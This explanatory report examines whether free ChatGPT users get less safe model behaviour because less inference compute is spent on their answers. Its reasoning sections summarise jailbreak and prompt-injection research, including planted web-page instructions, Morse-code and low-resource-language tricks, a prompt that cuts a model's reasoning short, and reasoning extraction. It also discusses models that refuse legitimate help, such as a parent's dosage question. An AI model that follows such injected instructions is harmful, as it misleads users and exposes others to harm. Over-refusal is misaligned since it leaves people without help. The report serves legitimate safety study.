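# Does throttled inference compute leave free-tier users with less safe model behaviour?

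## What is rationed, what counts as safe, and the argument to be tested

Companies that run chatbots usually offer a free version, or free tier, alongside paid ones. The free tier brings in no subscription money, and providers commonly keep its cost down by using less computation for each answer. This computation is called inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train the model. Giving some users less of it per answer is called compute rationing, or throttling. The worry is that free-tier users then get less safe behaviour as well as less capable help.

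Suppose two people ask the same chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, one on a free account and one on a paid account. Both see the same window and product name. The paid answer may draw on a larger model, lengthy intermediate reasoning, a web search on drug interactions, and a remark about weak kidneys that the user made forty messages earlier. The free answer may draw on none of these and still be word for word the same. Health questions are an ordinary use of these products. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the chat histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, and found that between 5 and 12 per cent of the conversations in each country concerned health.

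According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), free users were to get a model named Luna in August 2026, with a button for harder questions, while subscribers got the larger Sol and a slider to set how much thought goes into each reply. Ostrovsky writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that over 90 per cent of American AI users use free chatbots, which do only limited "thinking" per query.

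### What an answer costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 words in English. Reasoning models also produce tokens that don't appear in the answer but still count as output, so a two-line reply may use thousands of tokens.

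The usual approximation for the cost of an answer is:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Parameters are the numbers a model learned in training. The factor of two comes from matrix multiplication, in which each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. "Tokens processed" covers both the prompt and the generated text; *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) uses the formula in this form. The formula counts only "active" parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*.

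In a hypothetical example, a free user's question goes to a model with 20 billion active parameters, which processes 300 tokens, while a paying user's goes to one with 200 billion, which processes 3,000.

- Free answer: 2 × 20 billion × 300 = 12 trillion operations
- Paid answer: 2 × 200 billion × 3,000 = 1,200 trillion operations

The paid answer takes a hundred times as much compute as the free one, because the model is ten times the size and processes ten times as many tokens. These amounts are realistic. Epoch AI estimated that a 500-token answer from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, takes about 100 trillion operations, which falls between the free and paid figures.

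"Less compute" is ambiguous. By the same arithmetic, if the small model processes 3,000 tokens and the large one 300, both use 120 trillion operations. There is no reason to expect the two models to behave alike, since the small one reasons at length and the large one answers almost immediately.

The formula is rough. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, point out that it omits the compute used by attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. That compute grows with the square of the text's length, so it hardly matters for a typed question but matters a great deal for a long document. Epoch AI estimated that a GPT-4o query uses about 2.5 watt-hours with 10,000 tokens of input and almost 40 with 100,000, or some sixteen times the energy for ten times the text. A provider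 that wants to save money therefore has a reason to limit how much text a free user's model can take in.

Outsiders can rarely fill in the formula for a commercial chatbot, because the large providers do not publish parameter counts. Prices are an unreliable substitute because they can change for reasons other than model size. At launch, OpenAI charged developers $30 per million output tokens for Sol and $6 for Luna, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Within weeks, the company had cut Luna's price to $1.20, as Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The ratio between the two prices rose from five to twenty-five, but this does not mean that Luna had become five times smaller. OpenAI attributed the cut to efficiency improvements, and cheap Chinese competitors were putting pressure on prices at the time.

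### The forms of rationing

A provider can spend less on an answer in at least six ways.

- Model size: it sends the question to a model with fewer active parameters.
- Reasoning budget: it limits how many tokens the model may spend on intermediate reasoning before answering, a setting that providers also call reasoning effort.
- Number of samples: it generates one answer where it could have generated several and compared them.
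- Context window: it lowers the most text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once, so that the start of a long conversation drops out.
- Numerical precision: it stores the model's numbers in fewer bits, which engineers call quantization.
- Access to search: it withholds or limits web search, leaving the model to answer from its training.

Quantization and search don't fit the formula well. Quantization doesn't change the number of operations but lets the hardware do them faster. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, according to Epoch AI's figures. Search uses resources outside the model, and it also adds tokens, since the model has to process whatever the search returns.

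A cap on the number of messages differs from rationing because it reduces use without changing any answer. If a provider allows twenty messages a day, the twentieth answer can be as good as a subscriber's, and the user has to stop afterwards. Rationing can also occur without a cap, as in OpenAI's August 2026 arrangement, which gave free users unlimited text chats on the smaller model. A cap becomes rationing when the provider moves the user to a cheaper fallback model at the limit instead of ending the conversation.

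### Three outcomes

"Safe" covers a great deal, and three outcomes are both important and reasonably measurable.

Jailbreak resistance is a model's ability to withstand a prompt or conversation designed to extract help that developers trained it to refuse. Techniques described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language scarce in the training data, and splitting the task into innocent-looking questions. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, but they differ in what they count as an attempt. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran three separate tests. They gave the models openly harmful requests, which are not strictly speaking jailbreaks because they involve no trick, and counted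 refusals. They also planted stray instructions in the material the models were processing, which is called prompt injection, and counted how often the models ignored them. Finally, they gave the models secret keys and counted how often the keys stayed secret under attack. A good score on one of these tests does not guarantee a good score on the others.

A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. On a question with one right answer, a model can be right, be wrong, or decline to answer, so it can hallucinate less without being more accurate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on a set of factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and o4-mini 24 per cent. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26 per cent of the questions and o4-mini on 75 per cent, because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer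 about half of them.

Policy adherence means following the rules set by the provider or by a developer who has built an application on the model. Some of these rules concern vulnerable people. For instance, OpenAI trained its model to avoid romantic roleplay with users the company believes are under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for their real-world relationships. A model can stop following a rule during a friendly conversation, even when no attacker is involved.

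We have no particular reason to expect the three outcomes to rise and fall together. A model that declines more often will hallucinate less and may be harder to jailbreak, but it will break any rule that requires it to help. In the survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), users' two most common frustrations were hallucination and content filtering, and the usual remedies for one tend to make the other worse.

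Greater capability, too, can make a model more or less safe. A more capable model is presumably better at keeping track of a long list of rules. It is also better at carrying out an attacker's wishes, and in some experiments in OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), extra compute at first helped the attacker for roughly this reason. A small model may even find it easier to avoid hallucination. In OpenAI's example, a model that has learned no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in the language, while one that has learned a little must judge how far to trust its answer.

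A model that refuses too much is not safe either. If a parent whose child has swallowed some paracetamol asks what dose is dangerous, a refusal would count as caution on a crude test of harmful requests but leave the parent without help. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that act through software tools, warns against interpreting a low rate of harmful actions without also checking how many legitimate tasks the model completed. The same caution applies to factual errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, which removed some right answers as well as some wrong ones.

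### The model and the system around it

Model-level safety is how safely the model itself responds, without outside filters. System-level safeguards are the protections a provider puts around the model: classifiers that screen questions and answers, age checks, routing sensitive conversations to a different model, and account monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these external safeguards as a "second line of defence", and uses the term defence-in-depth for layering independent protections so that a single failure does not lead to harm.

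The distinction matters because two tiers may run different models behind the same filter. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 10 per cent of attacks succeed against a large model on the paid tier and 20 per cent succeed against a small model on the free tier, and that a shared filter stops 95 per cent of those successful attacks. The final rates are 0.5 per cent and 1 per cent. Attacks on the free tier still succeed twice as often, but the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to half a point. If the provider gives the free tier a stricter filter that stops 98 per cent, the free rate falls to 0.4 per cent, which is below the paid rate.

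This arithmetic assumes that the filter works equally well on both models' failures and that attackers do not adapt to it. The second assumption is optimistic, because filters are weakest against attacks designed to defeat them. Still, the arithmetic shows why a result about a bare model does not establish how the finished product will behave for its users. Wu and colleagues, for example, tested openly available models, and their results cover only model-level safety.

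### The argument

With these terms in place, the worry about free users can take the form of an argument.

1. Free users get less inference compute per answer than paying users.
2. Less inference compute makes a model's behaviour less safe.
3. Nothing else makes up the difference.
4. Therefore, free users are less protected.

Any of the premises could be false even if the others are true, so this report tests each one separately. Premise 1 looks the easiest to establish, but it is a claim about averages. A free user who asks for deeper reasoning may well receive more computation on that question than a subscriber who has chosen the quickest setting.

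Premise 2 contains several claims. Six forms of rationing and three outcomes make eighteen possible pairings, and evidence for one pairing is not evidence for the others. The best-known support comes from OpenAI's experiments of January 2025. Attacks on two reasoning models often became less successful as the models reasoned for longer, though OpenAI reported what it called significant exceptions. Wu and colleagues likewise found that longer reasoning helped models resist injected instructions but barely changed how often they refused openly harmful requests. Both findings concern the reasoning budget, so they do not show what happens when a provider shortens the context window or substitutes a smaller model.

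Model size raises a further difficulty, because a small model differs from a large one in more than the computation it uses. It has been through its own training, including safety training. When it behaves worse than a large model, the cause may be its size or the effort its developer put into aligning it, and a simple comparison cannot separate the two. Price does not help, because, as *Lumen-bench* notes, it measures neither training compute nor investment in alignment.

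Premise 3 is about compensation, which could come from filters or from extra safety training for the cheaper model. Compensation can also make the free tier safer than the paid one. If a premise fails, the conclusion could still be true, because free users could be less protected for reasons unrelated to compute, such as weaker age checks on people who use a chatbot without an account.

The conclusion compares free users with paying users at the same time. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described free users as restricted to the company's weakest model, and OpenAI objected that this model was better than the one free users had before. Both can be true, but only the first is relevant to the argument.

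Who is protected by safe behaviour depends on the kind of failure it prevents. The user bears the harm when an assistant gives a false answer about a medicine or obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker, and other people are at risk. If the free tier were easier to jailbreak, paying customers would be exposed to the consequences too, because an attacker can choose the tier that is easiest to break.

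## What free users of the main chatbots receive

ChatGPT is convenient for testing premise 1, that free users get less inference compute per answer, because OpenAI publishes dated notes when it changes a plan. It also has hundreds of millions of users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, put the weekly number at 700 million in August 2025, and a year later OpenAI put it at 1 billion.

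Neither figure separates free users from subscribers. Ostrovsky estimates that over 90 per cent of American AI users use free chatbots. If the same share applied to ChatGPT's billion weekly users, about 900 million people would use it free each week. But the estimate covers all chatbots and only American users, and some of those people may also have a paid account at work. "Hundreds of millions" is probably as precise as one can be.

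### How the free default changed

Until August 2025, free users and most paying users of ChatGPT started on the same model, GPT-4o. Free users could send it a limited number of messages before ChatGPT moved them to a fallback model. From May 2025 the fallback was GPT-4.1 mini, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, introduced automatic routing. ChatGPT classified each question and sent it either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned before answering. Subscribers could also select the reasoning model themselves. A free user with a hard question could therefore get extra computation without asking for it or knowing it existed.

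On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended this for free users and for subscribers to Go, a plan that then cost about $5 a month in certain regions. Their questions now went to the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they opened a menu and chose "Thinking". OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interpreted it as a way to save money that relied on people not checking which model they were using. Free users could still use reasoning, so the effect depended on how many of them opened the menu. OpenAI gave no figure, but Willison had noted that many users of the older model menu stayed on the default.

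In March 2026, the Thinking option in the menu began giving free users GPT-5.4 mini. Subscribers got the full GPT-5.4 Thinking and dropped to the mini model only when they used up their allowance.

All tiers used the same model for quick questions until August 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant had become the default for everyone that May, NDTV reported, although OpenAI kept the main GPT-5.5 model for paying customers. In August, Free and Go users moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, while Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol for both quick replies and longer reasoning. OpenAI also lifted the cap on free text chats that month and added a "Think" button for harder questions.

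OpenAI and The Decoder disagreed over this change. The reporter accepted OpenAI's point that Luna was a step up from GPT-5.5 Instant, but still objected that free users had lost all access to OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. In the outlet's own testing, the difference in quality was "hard to miss". The reporter added that many people don't realise this because they assume ChatGPT is the same product for everyone.

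OpenAI seems to be right about the improvement, since Luna also scored better than the old default on the company's internal test of factual accuracy. But the August change widened the difference between the free tier and the paid tiers at the time, and premise 1 is about that difference.

### The default in December 2026

It is hard to establish which model free users have now. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI began moving Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users to GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026 and planned to give Free and Go users GPT-6 Luna from 8 October. Moon (2026) reported the same plan in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*.

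OpenAI's later documents contradict this. In late November, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for Free and Go, both for ordinary questions and for Think, as did the *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* on 2 December. OpenAI's usage rates page lists GPT-6 Luna among the models available only in Work and Codex, its products for longer tasks and for programming.

Either OpenAI delayed or reversed the October move, or its staff have not corrected the help pages. The first explanation looks somewhat more likely, because whoever revised the November page to add GPT-6.2, a newer model for subscribers, left several statements about GPT-5.6 Luna in place. Moon's article appeared on the day the free rollout was due to begin, so it doesn't settle the matter.

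The difference matters little for premise 1, because in either case free users have Luna and subscribers have a larger Sol model. But free users may also be getting new releases later. OpenAI started giving GPT-6.2 to paying users on 23 November and set no date for Free and Go, according to *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026), a short news item written with AI tools and based on a report by the German outlet heise. If the help pages are right, free users are now two releases behind subscribers as well as on a smaller model.

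### The plans side by side

The table shows what OpenAI offers in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The context windows come from AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, which reproduces OpenAI's plan table as of September 2026. OpenAI may have changed them since. "Instant" is the setting for fast replies.

| | Free | Go | Plus | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI's documents conflict) | Same as Free | GPT-6.2, as it rolls out | GPT-6.2, as it rolls out; also GPT-6 Pro |
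| Reasoning | Think button, using Luna | Think button, using Luna | Instant, Medium, High | Instant to Extra High, and Pro |
| Context window, Instant | 27,000 tokens | 54,000 | 54,000 | 128,000 |
| Context window, reasoning | No figure found | 256,000 | 256,000 | 400,000 |
| Fallback model | None stated for everyday text chats, which have no cap | None stated for everyday text chats, which have no cap | May move to another available model at a reasoning limit | On the $200 plan, from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 at Medium |
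| Web search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Precision, temperature, samples per answer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

ChatGPT Go subscribers pay, but they get the same model and the same Think button as free users. Their main gain in computation is a longer context window. Model size therefore differs between Go and Plus rather than between free and paid plans.

The model that free users get also depends on the product. In Codex, they get GPT-5.6 Terra, which sits between Luna and Sol. For voice conversations, they get a "mini" model. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) noted in July that people who use ChatGPT without logging in don't get Sol either. OpenAI's model page doesn't specify what they get instead.

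The context window is the clearest case of rationing, because it can be compared without knowing a model's size. Free users get 27,000 tokens, which is about 20,000 words by OpenAI's rule of thumb for English, counting both the user's messages and the replies. Developers who pay for GPT-5.6 models directly can use windows of 1,050,000 tokens, almost forty times as many, so the free limit is OpenAI's choice for the plan rather than a constraint of the model family. When a free conversation reaches its limit, ChatGPT shows a notice that the chat is full, and the user can start a new one immediately.

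In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the context window for fast replies was 16,000 tokens on the free plan and 32,000 on Plus. By September both windows had grown by more than two thirds, and the free one was still exactly half the size of the Plus one.

OpenAI appears to restrict search less than the other resources it rations. Free users can search the web, so the model can look up a new medicine instead of relying on memory alone. But it may not run a search, or may read fewer results than a subscriber's model would, and OpenAI gives no figures on either.

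### What OpenAI does not disclose

OpenAI's help pages describe models, thinking levels and usage limits. They don't give the number of parameters in Luna or Sol, the numerical precision at which each plan's model runs, or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. They also don't specify how much longer Luna reasons when someone presses Think. According to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Limits 2026*, OpenAI publishes no separate usage limit for the button.

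Since October 2026, GPT-6 Pro has been able to use several agents at once on different parts of a task, and Pro subscribers can watch their progress. Free users don't get this extra computation. It is unknown whether ChatGPT, on any plan, ever generates several complete answers to an ordinary question and selects the best.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI shortens reasoning or changes precision when its servers are under strain. In June 2026 it warned that the number of free messages could vary with "system conditions", among other factors, but that warning concerned only how often people could use the model. There is no evidence here that OpenAI makes either change, but users have no published setting to compare with the model's behaviour.

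ChatGPT's arrangements can't be assumed to apply to other services. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, kept its Opus 4.7 model behind a paywall in May 2026, according to NDTV. This shows that the best model available to free and paying users differed at that time, but not what reasoning budget, context window or fallback model Claude's free users receive now. Premise 1 also needs separate evidence for Google's Gemini, since the case made here covers only ChatGPT.

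### Why price is only a rough guide

Since parameter counts are secret, the prices that OpenAI charges developers are the nearest public indication of what each model costs to run. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, September 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
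| GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 | $4.00 | $20.00 |

At these prices, a conversation with 1,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer would cost 0.035 cents with GPT-6 Luna and 0.7 cents with GPT-6 Sol, twenty times as much. The Think button could close this gap, because reasoning tokens count as output. Luna would have to produce about 13,800 tokens of reasoning and answer to cost as much as Sol's immediate reply. A difficult problem might take that many, although OpenAI doesn't publish how much reasoning Luna does in ChatGPT.

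The ratio between the output prices of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna rose from five to twenty-five, then fell to about seventeen by late September after a cut to Sol's price, so it doesn't show that Sol uses twenty times the compute per token. OpenAI attributes the lower GPT-6 prices to improvements in inference and caching (storing work so that the system needn't repeat it).

Other companies' prices change for reasons even less related to the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek charges twice as much for its V4.1-Flash at peak hours as at other times. Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash is due to double on 1 January 2027. The twentyfold price gap between Luna and Sol is good evidence that Luna is cheaper to run, but only weak evidence of how much cheaper.

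### Reductions for paying users

OpenAI has also rationed computation within its paid plans. In early 2026, subscribers who used GPT-5.2 Thinking could choose how long the model reasoned. On 10 January OpenAI lowered two of the settings, Standard and Light, saying it had observed that users preferred faster responses. In the same update it accidentally lowered Extended, the setting for users who wanted more reasoning than Standard provided. OpenAI lowered Standard slightly again on 3 February and restored Extended the next day.

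Subscribers who had chosen longer thinking therefore got less of it for 25 days, under the same label. OpenAI didn't publish the size of any of these reductions, so it is impossible to tell whether they mattered much. The Standard setting mattered more than Extended, because it had replaced Extended as the default for Plus. The company said it periodically adjusts default thinking times based on experiments that balance quality against speed. That may well be the true motive, but shorter reasoning also costs less, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted.

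Fallback models were once a feature of the free tier but now matter more to subscribers. In June 2026 Plus and Go users could send 160 messages every three hours before ChatGPT moved them to a mini model. The current $200 Pro plan has a weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro, after which ChatGPT switches to an older model at Medium effort. Free text chats now start on the small model and stay there, so they no longer have a comparable fallback.

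For ChatGPT, Premise 1 is therefore well supported as a description of what each plan offers, at least between Free and the Plus and Pro plans. It is less certain for any particular answer, especially since 14 September 2026, when OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from fast replies to reasoning, except for safety purposes. Subscribers who leave the slider on Instant now get a quick reply even to a hard question, and OpenAI publishes no figures that would show whether a free user who presses Think receives more computation.

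## Reasoning budget and resistance to jailbreaks and injected instructions

A free ChatGPT user who doesn't press the Think button gets a quick reply with little or no intermediate reasoning. This form of rationing is easier to study than most because researchers can change the reasoning budget without changing the model or its training.

### How reasoning could protect a model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to recommend a certain loan company. A model that answers at once has to prioritise the user's request from the first word. A model that reasons first can write out that the user wanted a summary, that the loan instruction came from the page, and that its rules forbid following instructions from web pages. It then generates its answer from both the original text and these notes, which should make it more likely to ignore the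 hidden instruction.

In December 2024, OpenAI researchers described deliberative alignment, a training method built on this idea. They taught models the text of safety policies and trained them to recall and apply the relevant rules before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives much the same rationale for the company's current reasoning models.

If a model depends on reasoning to apply its rules, a smaller reasoning budget could make it less safe. But reasoning can prevent only some failures, and it can't supply a rule that nobody wrote. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI list four conditions for resisting an attack: the model must distinguish instructions from the material it is working on, written rules must cover the case, the model must know those rules, and it must apply them correctly to a prompt unlike those in its training. The researchers found that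 extra reasoning helped with applying rules, but they didn't study the other three conditions.

### OpenAI's experiments with o1

The researchers published their results in January 2025. They asked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, for different amounts of reasoning and recorded how often attacks succeeded. They didn't train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect, so any improvement must come from the extra reasoning.

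The researchers also varied the attacker's effort, which let them see how much reasoning a model needed to withstand each level. In one attack, they filled the prompt with more and more examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. Another used an attacker built on a language model, which had up to 25 attempts and could learn from its failures. In the browsing tests, they planted an increasing number of instructions on a web page.

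The simplest tasks were mathematical problems. The researchers told the model to ignore everything inside a marked block of text and solve the problem outside it. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply it by seven. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed strength, the success rate tended towards zero as reasoning increased. In the multiply-by-seven tests, the success rate rose at first, probably because a model with very little reasoning couldn't do the calculation the attacker wanted.

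Arithmetic is remote from most people's safety concerns, but the rule is clear and anyone can check whether the attack worked. The browsing test was also easy to check, and it was more realistic. The model received a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a particular word instead. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most versions of the test. It also approached zero when the model had to read a series of web results with the planted instructions in the last one.

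Extra reasoning also helped a version of o1 that could process images better identify pictures that attackers had altered to mislead it. In another test, the researchers gave the attacker direct access to the numbers that represent text inside the model, access that ordinary chatbot users don't have. More reasoning still helped in nearly every task, although sufficiently strong attacks of this kind often succeeded.

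The results for jailbreaks were mixed. In one test, the researchers combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 known jailbreaks. For each request, they scored the model only on the most harmful tenth of its responses, as if the attacker already knew which jailbreaks worked best. Resistance rose almost steadily with more reasoning. In another test, an automated attacker could rewrite the forbidden requests without restriction. Extra reasoning made little difference there, and the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

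OpenAI's explanation is that the requests in the second test were ambiguous. Many sought information that also has legitimate uses, and the attacker typically removed any sign of bad intent early on. OpenAI's policies might well allow the model to answer the reworded question, but the automatic grader compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as a success. In a similar case, the model refused to help someone plagiarise academic work but described common methods when asked how people had done so in the past. The grader marked this as a violation, though the researchers saw nothing illegal in the answer.

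This explanation is plausible, but it only partly excuses the result. If an attacker can obtain dangerous details by hiding their purpose, the model's compliance with its policy doesn't make the people at risk any safer. The provider would have to change the policy or look for signs of intent elsewhere, such as in the rest of the conversation.

The researchers also asked 40 people to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they were attacking. They sought erotic content, help with illicit behaviour, extremist content and material on self-harm, and continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels, which gave 80 transferred attacks per level.

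| Level of reasoning | Transferred attacks that succeeded | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

Resistance was clearly weakest at the lowest reasoning level, where testers needed about half as many attempts as at the highest level and transferred attacks worked almost twice as often. The differences between the middle levels are too small to mean much, and the top three levels differ by only about two transferred attacks out of 80. A free user might therefore get much of the benefit from a modest amount of reasoning, although 20 successful prompts per level is a small sample. Even at the highest level, testers still succeeded after about 23 attempts on average.

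The researchers also found a prompt that made models reason less, which left them easier to attack. The prompt worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. The researchers suggest that a provider could watch for unusually short reasoning as a warning sign.

At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. In these long cases, the models seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. Although a larger budget made the models safer on average, a long wait for an answer is not evidence that the answer is safe.

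### Open models and visible reasoning

In July 2025, Wu and colleagues examined whether smaller, openly available models benefit in the same way. They tested twelve models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, including members of the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families. To control how long each model reasoned, they used a technique called budget forcing:

1. The researcher sets a budget, for example 1,000 reasoning tokens.
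2. The model begins to reason, and the software counts its tokens.
3. If the model reaches the budget, the software inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:". The model then has to answer immediately.
4. If the model tries to finish early, the software leaves out the marker and adds the word "Wait," so that the model continues.

When the reasoning budget was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to about 75 per cent. The share of attacks in which it kept a secret key safe rose from around 60 to around 80 per cent.

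The prompts in these tests contained explicit rules, such as an order not to follow any other instructions in the data. The researchers think that longer reasoning helped models recognise and obey such rules. The budget hardly mattered for openly harmful requests, which left more to the model's judgement. Qwen3-8B refused about 70 per cent of them whether it had 100 tokens or 16,000. Like OpenAI, the researchers suggest ambiguity as a possible reason.

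The smallest budget in these experiments was 100 tokens, so they don't show what happens when a model answers without reasoning.

These figures describe final answers. When the researchers graded the reasoning instead, as if the attacker could read it, the trend reversed. R1-Qwen-14B scored about 90 per cent for resisting planted instructions with 100 reasoning tokens and below 20 per cent with 16,000. Its score for protecting secret keys fell by roughly 60 per cent over the same range. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20 to 40 per cent.

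Some decline is inevitable, because every extra token is another opportunity for forbidden content to appear. If each token has at least a probability *p* of containing such content, the chance that it appears somewhere in *L* tokens is at least:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If the chance *p* of a slip at each token is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one slip is about 1 per cent over 100 tokens and about 80 per cent over 16,000. The risk in real models varies from token to token, but the chance of at least one slip can't fall as the visible text gets longer.

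A slip in the model's reasoning is not always harmful. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page wants the model to carry them out, so the attack fails if the model repeats them in its reasoning and then ignores them. But if the reasoning reveals a secret key or dangerous instructions, they can do damage as soon as an attacker reads them, even if the final answer is a refusal.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide their models' reasoning, whereas many open models reveal it, as did xAI's Grok through its paid developer service. The results for final answers are therefore more relevant to someone using ChatGPT. Hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, however. In a competition to extract it from o1-preview and o1-mini, participants succeeded with both models at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

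Hiding the reasoning also doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call outside software during their reasoning, then planted instructions to make them do so unsafely. A model from the Phi family resisted every attack when it reasoned for 100 tokens, but only about 87 per cent at 8,000. The models had no real tools and only wrote out the calls, so the result is an early warning about agents and doesn't measure the risk in a commercial product.

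### When longer reasoning helps

Other research seems to contradict OpenAI's results more directly. *SafeChain*, a 2025 paper by Jiang, Xu and colleagues, found that some open models became safer when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning. According to Fortune (2025), another study found that attacks that buried a harmful request among harmless reasoning steps succeeded 27 per cent of the time with minimal reasoning and at least 80 per cent of the time with long reasoning chains.

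*Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found that, on average, attacks succeeded slightly less often against reasoning models (42.5 per cent) than against similar models without reasoning (45.5 per cent). But the results varied widely by attack, with the reasoning models doing up to 32 percentage points worse against one type of automated jailbreak and almost 30 points better against an attack that used malicious web code. The study compared different models, so some of the differences may come from their training.

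Training probably explains much of the conflict between the other studies as well. A model trained to reason about safety policies can use extra tokens to apply those policies. One trained to reason mainly about mathematics and programming may use the same tokens to work out how to fulfil a harmful request, so suppressing its reasoning could easily make it safer.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes a more general hypothesis that extra compute should help more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, simple ways of spending more compute made models much more resistant, provided that they were already fairly resistant. Developers can therefore get more protection from the same number of tokens by first training the model, even lightly, on examples of attacks.

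Cutting the reasoning budget on a free tier may therefore reduce safety more for a model that was trained well against attacks than for one that was trained badly. The well-trained model could still be much safer, since it starts from a higher level of safety.

The benefit of reasoning also depends on how clear the rules are. In experiments by OpenAI and by Wu and colleagues, reasoning helped most when the model had a definite rule to follow, such as ignoring instructions in a certain block of text. It helped least when the model had to judge whether a request was harmful, especially when the attacker could keep rewording it.

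Another difference is who controls the reasoning. When a user or provider requests more effort, the model can spend the extra tokens checking its rules. In the study that Fortune described, the attacker supplied much of the reasoning chain and could fill it with distractions. This is evidence of a weakness in reasoning models, but not that an ordinary user would be safer with reasoning turned off.

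### Evidence from 2026

The o1 models are now old, and developers have since changed how they train models against attacks. The most direct recent comparison comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the tests Anthropic ran on the model. It also covers two other Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, each tested with reasoning on and off.

The tests used an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. It planted instructions in 40 coding scenarios and in 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen, making 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger attacker for the coding scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when Anthropic had turned off its filters for injected instructions.

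| Test | Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Coding, original attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Reasoning made the model safer in four of the six comparisons and less safe in two. The two largest effects were improvements. Reasoning cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 by about half, and it reduced successful computer-use attacks on Opus 5 from 100 to 5 out of 2,800.

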